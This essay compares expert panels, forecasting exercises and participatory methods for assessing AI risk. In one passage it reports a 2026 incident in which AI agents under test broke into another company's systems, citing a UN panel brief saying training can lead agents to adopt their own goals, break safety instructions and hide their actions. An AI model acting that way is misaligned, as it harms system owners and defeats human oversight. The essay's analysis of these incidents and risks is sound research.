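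The two groups disagreed mainly about four things: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A political scientist could have helped with the last question, which is about institutions, but probably couldn't have settled it, because the groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

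However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. A report with only the forecasts for 2100 would not have shown this agreement.

A single estimate from such a divided panel would depend heavily on who was on it. If every sceptic says 0.12% and every worried member says 20%, an evenly split panel of 22 averages about 10%. With 18 sceptics and four worried members the average is 3.7%, and with four sceptics and 18 worried members it is 16.4%. An organiser could produce any of these figures by choosing the members, without changing anyone's mind, and nobody on the panel would believe the 10% figure. Publishing both estimates with the reasons for each would be more honest.

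Adversarial collaborations do better when the two sides can run an experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, but some had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be tested by experiment today. The sceptics in the AI project said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments.

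### Forty experts at the United Nations

One such demonstration came in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was the subject of the first thematic brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It reviews evidence for governments on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover the pressure on nuclear powers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, whoever its members are.

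The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven subjects, which include the economy, the environment, human rights, information and democracy, and personal autonomy. The International AI Safety Report had cut many of these subjects earlier that year, partly on the grounds that the UN panel and other bodies would study the broader concerns. That division of labour seems to have worked, at least judging by the chapter headings. Bengio chairs both projects, which again suggests that an assessment's mandate can matter more than its chair's background.

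The September brief shows how a mixed panel handled a case with both technical and organisational causes. In its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. It considers it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and hide what they do. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between countries as well as how companies run themselves.

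This ranking may be right, because better security at one company wouldn't fix a training method that many companies use. A critic of technical assessments might still see it as deference to the computer scientists. Outsiders would need to know what the other members thought before the discussion to tell which it was, so the panel could publish the members' separate judgements alongside the joint text.

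Joint texts also have drawbacks. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the definition of AI in the preliminary report, which all 40 experts had to accept. It builds on OECD and EU definitions, but in his view it obscures the people who design and develop AI even more. He thinks the panel made a political choice while trying to be neutral.

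Salvaggio also quotes a bullet point on page 38 in which the report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". So the panel did acknowledge human responsibility, and a definition of AI isn't meant to list the causes of harm. His worry is still reasonable, because lawmakers are more likely to copy the definition than the bullet point.

### Social science in the climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has a much longer record of combining natural and social science. One of its working groups assesses the physical climate, another the effects on people and nature, and a third the ways to reduce emissions. Social scientists are a large part of the third group, but for a long time most of them were economists. David Victor, the only political scientist among the group's 35 coordinating lead authors for the previous report, wrote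 in *Nature* in 2015 that nearly two thirds of them were economists.

That report, published in 2014, shows that a panel can include many social scientists and still hold politics constant. Its benchmark estimates of the cost of limiting warming assumed that every country began cutting emissions immediately, under a single worldwide carbon price. No such price existed or was likely to. The authors knew this and also estimated the extra cost of delay, but the benchmark left out the political obstacles that had prevented action for decades. Economists had chosen it because it made their models comparable, and engineers test safeguards in normal conditions for a similar reason.

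The IPCC has since broadened its coverage. Its 2022 report on reducing emissions had a full chapter on demand and social aspects, including habits, status and inequality. This suggests that a large institution can correct a narrow choice of disciplines, though the IPCC took more than 30 years to do so.

Governments must also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which has most obviously weakened the political findings. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the 2014 chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates removed anything that made even one government uncomfortable. They also dropped charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material remained in the full chapters, but a minister is more likely to read the summary.

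An AI panel that reported on regulatory capture or the danger of coups would meet the same resistance, since some of the governments approving the text might recognise themselves in it. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose their authority if they neglect either credibility with scientists or legitimacy with governments. Line-by-line approval gives a report legitimacy with governments, because they can't easily dispute a sentence they have accepted. The IPCC limits the damage from governments' edits by letting scientists keep control of the full chapters, so anyone can compare them with the summary and see what was taken out.

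## Do participatory scenarios find failure paths that experts overlook?

A panel of climate scientists, economists and sociologists is still a panel of experts. Participatory scenarios are accounts of possible futures that non-experts write or act out, drawing on what they know from their jobs and daily lives. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio calls participatory methods especially helpful for identifying "higher-priority risks to users". Identifying risks to users is a narrower task than finding the ways AI could damage a democracy.

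In the studies so far, participants mostly described dangers that experts had already listed. They weighted these dangers differently and often explained in more detail how one problem leads to the next, but they rarely identified entirely new failure paths.

### Short stories about the news

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents in August and September 2023 to write fiction about generative AI. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 people with experience in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 52 who worked in information technology. Each person read a short introduction to the technology, then wrote a story of about 300 words in which AI harmed the news in their own society five years ahead. The story needed a plot and characters with motives, and its main character had to come from the writer's own group.

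The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of haste or AI writing, which left 119. Two researchers separately coded 30 stories and agreed on a set of categories. One of them then coded the rest.

Nearly every story involved a decline in the quality of news. Job losses, fake news and polarisation were also common in all three groups. News consumers wrote more than the others about personal well-being, while hacking came up mainly among the technology workers.

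The connections between these problems are more useful than the list. In many stories, a newsroom short of money lets AI write articles that nobody has time to check. In others, the resulting errors leave readers unable to tell what is true, and they turn on one another. Experts would probably list this as "misinformation", which describes the outcome but leaves out the budget decision that led to it, which a publisher could still change. Kieslich and colleagues count the economic pressure on media workers, and the moral dilemmas it creates, as new compared with earlier expert lists for language models and image generators.

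The technology workers' stories also included unemployment, discrimination and political manipulation, although these workers proposed technical fixes, such as automated fact-checking, far more often than the other groups did. In contrast, the AI researchers who answered University College London's open question about their main worry rarely mentioned institutions. Asking for a story about people with motives may bring out social causes that asking for a single worry doesn't. The comparison is rough because working in IT doesn't make someone an AI researcher, but it suggests that changing the question could help as much as changing the participants.

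Participants also judged whether the EU's plan to require labels on AI-generated content would prevent the harm in their story. Among the writers and journalists, 29% thought labels would do nothing to prevent it, compared with 18% of technology workers and 15% of news consumers. Some pointed out that people who spread lies on purpose would ignore the rule. Others expected readers to stop noticing the labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packs.

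*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) uses a cheaper version of the method, in which a language model writes short narratives set in the United States in 2029. The prompt specifies the type of harm, so the stories could help readers picture dangers that are already on a list, but they are a poor way to discover unlisted ones.

### Questionnaires and Reddit posts

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to imagine two technologies, one similar to current chatbots and a much more capable one five to ten years later. Participants listed tasks for each and picked the one that AI would change most. They then described the benefits, the harm from misuse or poor performance, and who would suffer. Finally, they imagined that nobody ever built the technology and decided whether anyone should. Three researchers developed categories from about a quarter of the answers, and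 GPT-4 applied them to the rest.

When describing misuse, 13% of participants mentioned the manipulation of people and 6% mentioned human extinction. Even so, 83% wanted their chosen application to go ahead. The best predictor of this decision was how much harm they expected from *not* having it, a kind of harm that lists of AI risks don't normally cover.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model selected 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers then compared these categories with MIT's list of 24 risks, which the Delphi panel had also rated. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks, partly covered eight and missed three.

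| Study | Expert list used for comparison | What participants added | What was rare or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues | Several, for language models and image generators | Economic pressure and moral dilemmas in media work | Environmental costs |
| Mun and colleagues | One list from 2023 | Distrust of AI and of institutions, stalled progress | Environmental costs, the work of preparing training data |
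| Rowe and colleagues | MIT's 24 risks | Unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, premature use of AI at work, grief over AI companions that companies withdraw | Concentration of power, the welfare and rights of AI systems |

Some of the additions overlap with existing categories. The expert list that Mun and colleagues used already had a category for trustworthiness and autonomy, which is close to distrust. Unfair pay for delivery drivers could fit under MIT's headings for discrimination or inequality. The added detail is still valuable, because a labour inspector who read only a heading like "unfair discrimination" wouldn't know to examine a delivery app's pay formula.

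The absence of concentrated power from the Reddit categories is more surprising, since the Delphi experts placed it among their top concerns. But this absence does not show that the public is unconcerned. Rowe and colleagues told the model to leave out generic complaints about corporate policies, and to include hypothetical harms only if the writer expressed distress. They built the categories from the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 ideas. They found posts about the missing topics, but too few to justify a separate category. Discarding rare ideas makes sense for tracking common complaints, but not for finding a failure path that almost everyone has overlooked.

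People may also notice the end of a failure path more easily than its beginning. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Eight experts had already judged which kind of failure each scenario showed. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with the developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected its data. People may also overlook other choices a company makes, such as its bonus scheme.

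Developers' lists of risks have gaps too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) gathers risks from nearly half a million model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. It treats the cards as a detailed guide to particular models, but relies on researchers' lists and incident reports for examples of broader, systemic harm.

### News coverage as a cheaper source

Newspapers already describe how technology affects people, so researchers can study these effects without recruiting participants. Allaham and colleagues extracted 36,793 negative effects of AI from 12,385 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o assigned each effect to one of the seven broad categories in MIT's taxonomy or to "other".

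The study reports how often known risk categories appear in news articles, so it can't show whether journalists had found a failure path that experts missed. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. Misinformation was the least common of the seven categories in the research papers behind MIT's taxonomy but played a larger role in the news.

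Broad categories can also make opposing concerns look alike to an assessor who sees only the percentages. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content featured in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% from left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on cases such as the arrest of an eight-months-pregnant woman after facial recognition software wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect.

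### Acting out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about competition to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

Players form four or more teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between technologies and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words and keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. For the study, three facilitators separately listed what they had learned. Alexander Saeri, who later led the MIT Delphi study, helped them group the recurring events into 12 storylines.

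Companies often assured governments that safety came first while neglecting it internally. Teams stole one another's AI models. When one national bloc was about to win, the other sometimes used military force to stop it. American elections disrupted long-term plans, and governments mostly reacted too late.

None of this would surprise a specialist in AI policy, but the game includes governments, which the race model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. In the game, a new president can abandon an agreement, or a state can take over a company. Running the game made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

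The games can't establish how likely any of these events is, and a race in a game isn't evidence that a real one would occur, because the rules set one up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game, judged the players' moves and pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. The results therefore mostly reflect experts using a different method and provide little evidence about what outsiders would add. The players' own politics may matter too, since even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

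### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a small group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a subject and make recommendations. In November 2023 the People's Panel on AI, 11 people from across England, spent a week following events around the Bletchley Park summit. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations based on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals by 40 people in French-speaking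 Switzerland and a survey of 734 residents.

These panels produced proposals, so they are better evidence of what people want done than of how they think things could go wrong. They are also too small to find rare ideas reliably. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a particular failure path. The chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 21% for a jury of 24 and 33% for an assembly of 40, but 95% for a survey of 295. Discussion might help a panel work out new ideas together, but it could also steer everyone towards whatever the invited experts talked about.

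### What critics object to

Participants may just be repeating what they have read in the news. Kieslich and colleagues partly agree. They think every group raised jobs and disinformation because the public already debates them, and that environmental harms were missing because the public doesn't. But the groups also wrote about problems specific to their own work. On Reddit, psychological distress was the third most common category, with 14% of posts. The closest category in the news articles, overreliance on AI and loss of human autonomy, was the least common, at 9%. The definitions and dates differ, so this is only weak evidence that Reddit users weren't echoing the press.

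Organisers also influence the results. The introduction for the story writers named accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, and inaccurate and biased news then appeared in all three groups' stories. Organisers influence experts' lists too, and Saeri and colleagues note that 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America. Participation hasn't corrected that imbalance so far, because the story writers all lived in the EU and the *Particip-AI* questionnaire's respondents all lived in the United States.

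A more technical objection is that vivid stories seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. A story with five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, has only a 17% chance of happening in full. Kieslich and colleagues paid a £2 bonus for the stories they judged most creative, specific, believable and plausible. The bonus is a good incentive for finding ideas, but the winning stories would be a bad basis for estimating probabilities.

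The last objection is that few of these exercises change a decision. Four months after the English panel, Connected by Data (2024), which ran it, claimed only that it was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. In Ireland, Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes a parliamentary committee's recommendation to hold a citizens' assembly, more than a year after the healthcare jury had reported. But Ireland also has one of the best counterexamples, a citizens' assembly set up by its parliament in 2016 that recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee had to consider the result, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. Requiring officials to respond probably matters more than the participants' expertise, since officials can also ignore experts, as they did before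 Three Mile Island.

### A fairer comparison

None of these studies gave lay people and AI risk experts the same task and then compared their answers without knowing who had written them. An experiment that did so could also deal with most of the objections:

1. Several hundred lay people from different regions and a similar number of experts write short scenarios. Half of each group receives a different introduction, so that the organisers can measure how much their framing matters.
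2. An editor reduces each story to a plain chain of causes and removes anything that reveals the author's background.
3. Two coders, who don't know which group wrote which chain, compare every link with MIT's list and with recent news coverage. They keep ideas that only one person had.
4. Forecasters estimate the probability of the new chains, mixed with some familiar ones. Half of them read the full story and half read only the plain chain, which shows how much vividness raises their estimates.
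5. A regulator or company agrees beforehand to reply in writing, by a set date, to every new chain above a certain level of risk.

If the experts' stories contained as many new chains as the public's, the benefit would come from writing scenarios, and an AI company could get much of it by asking its own staff to write some. If the public's stories contained more, the company would have a reason to pay to recruit members of the public. If forecasters rated nearly all the new chains as negligible, the existing lists would probably be good enough for the dangers that people can imagine in a short story.

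The fourth step would work best for paths that move quickly, because nobody can soon check a forecast that citizens will lose their political influence over 30 years. For slower paths, forecasters could still be scored on an early link, such as whether a government replaces a certain share of its benefits officers with AI within two years.
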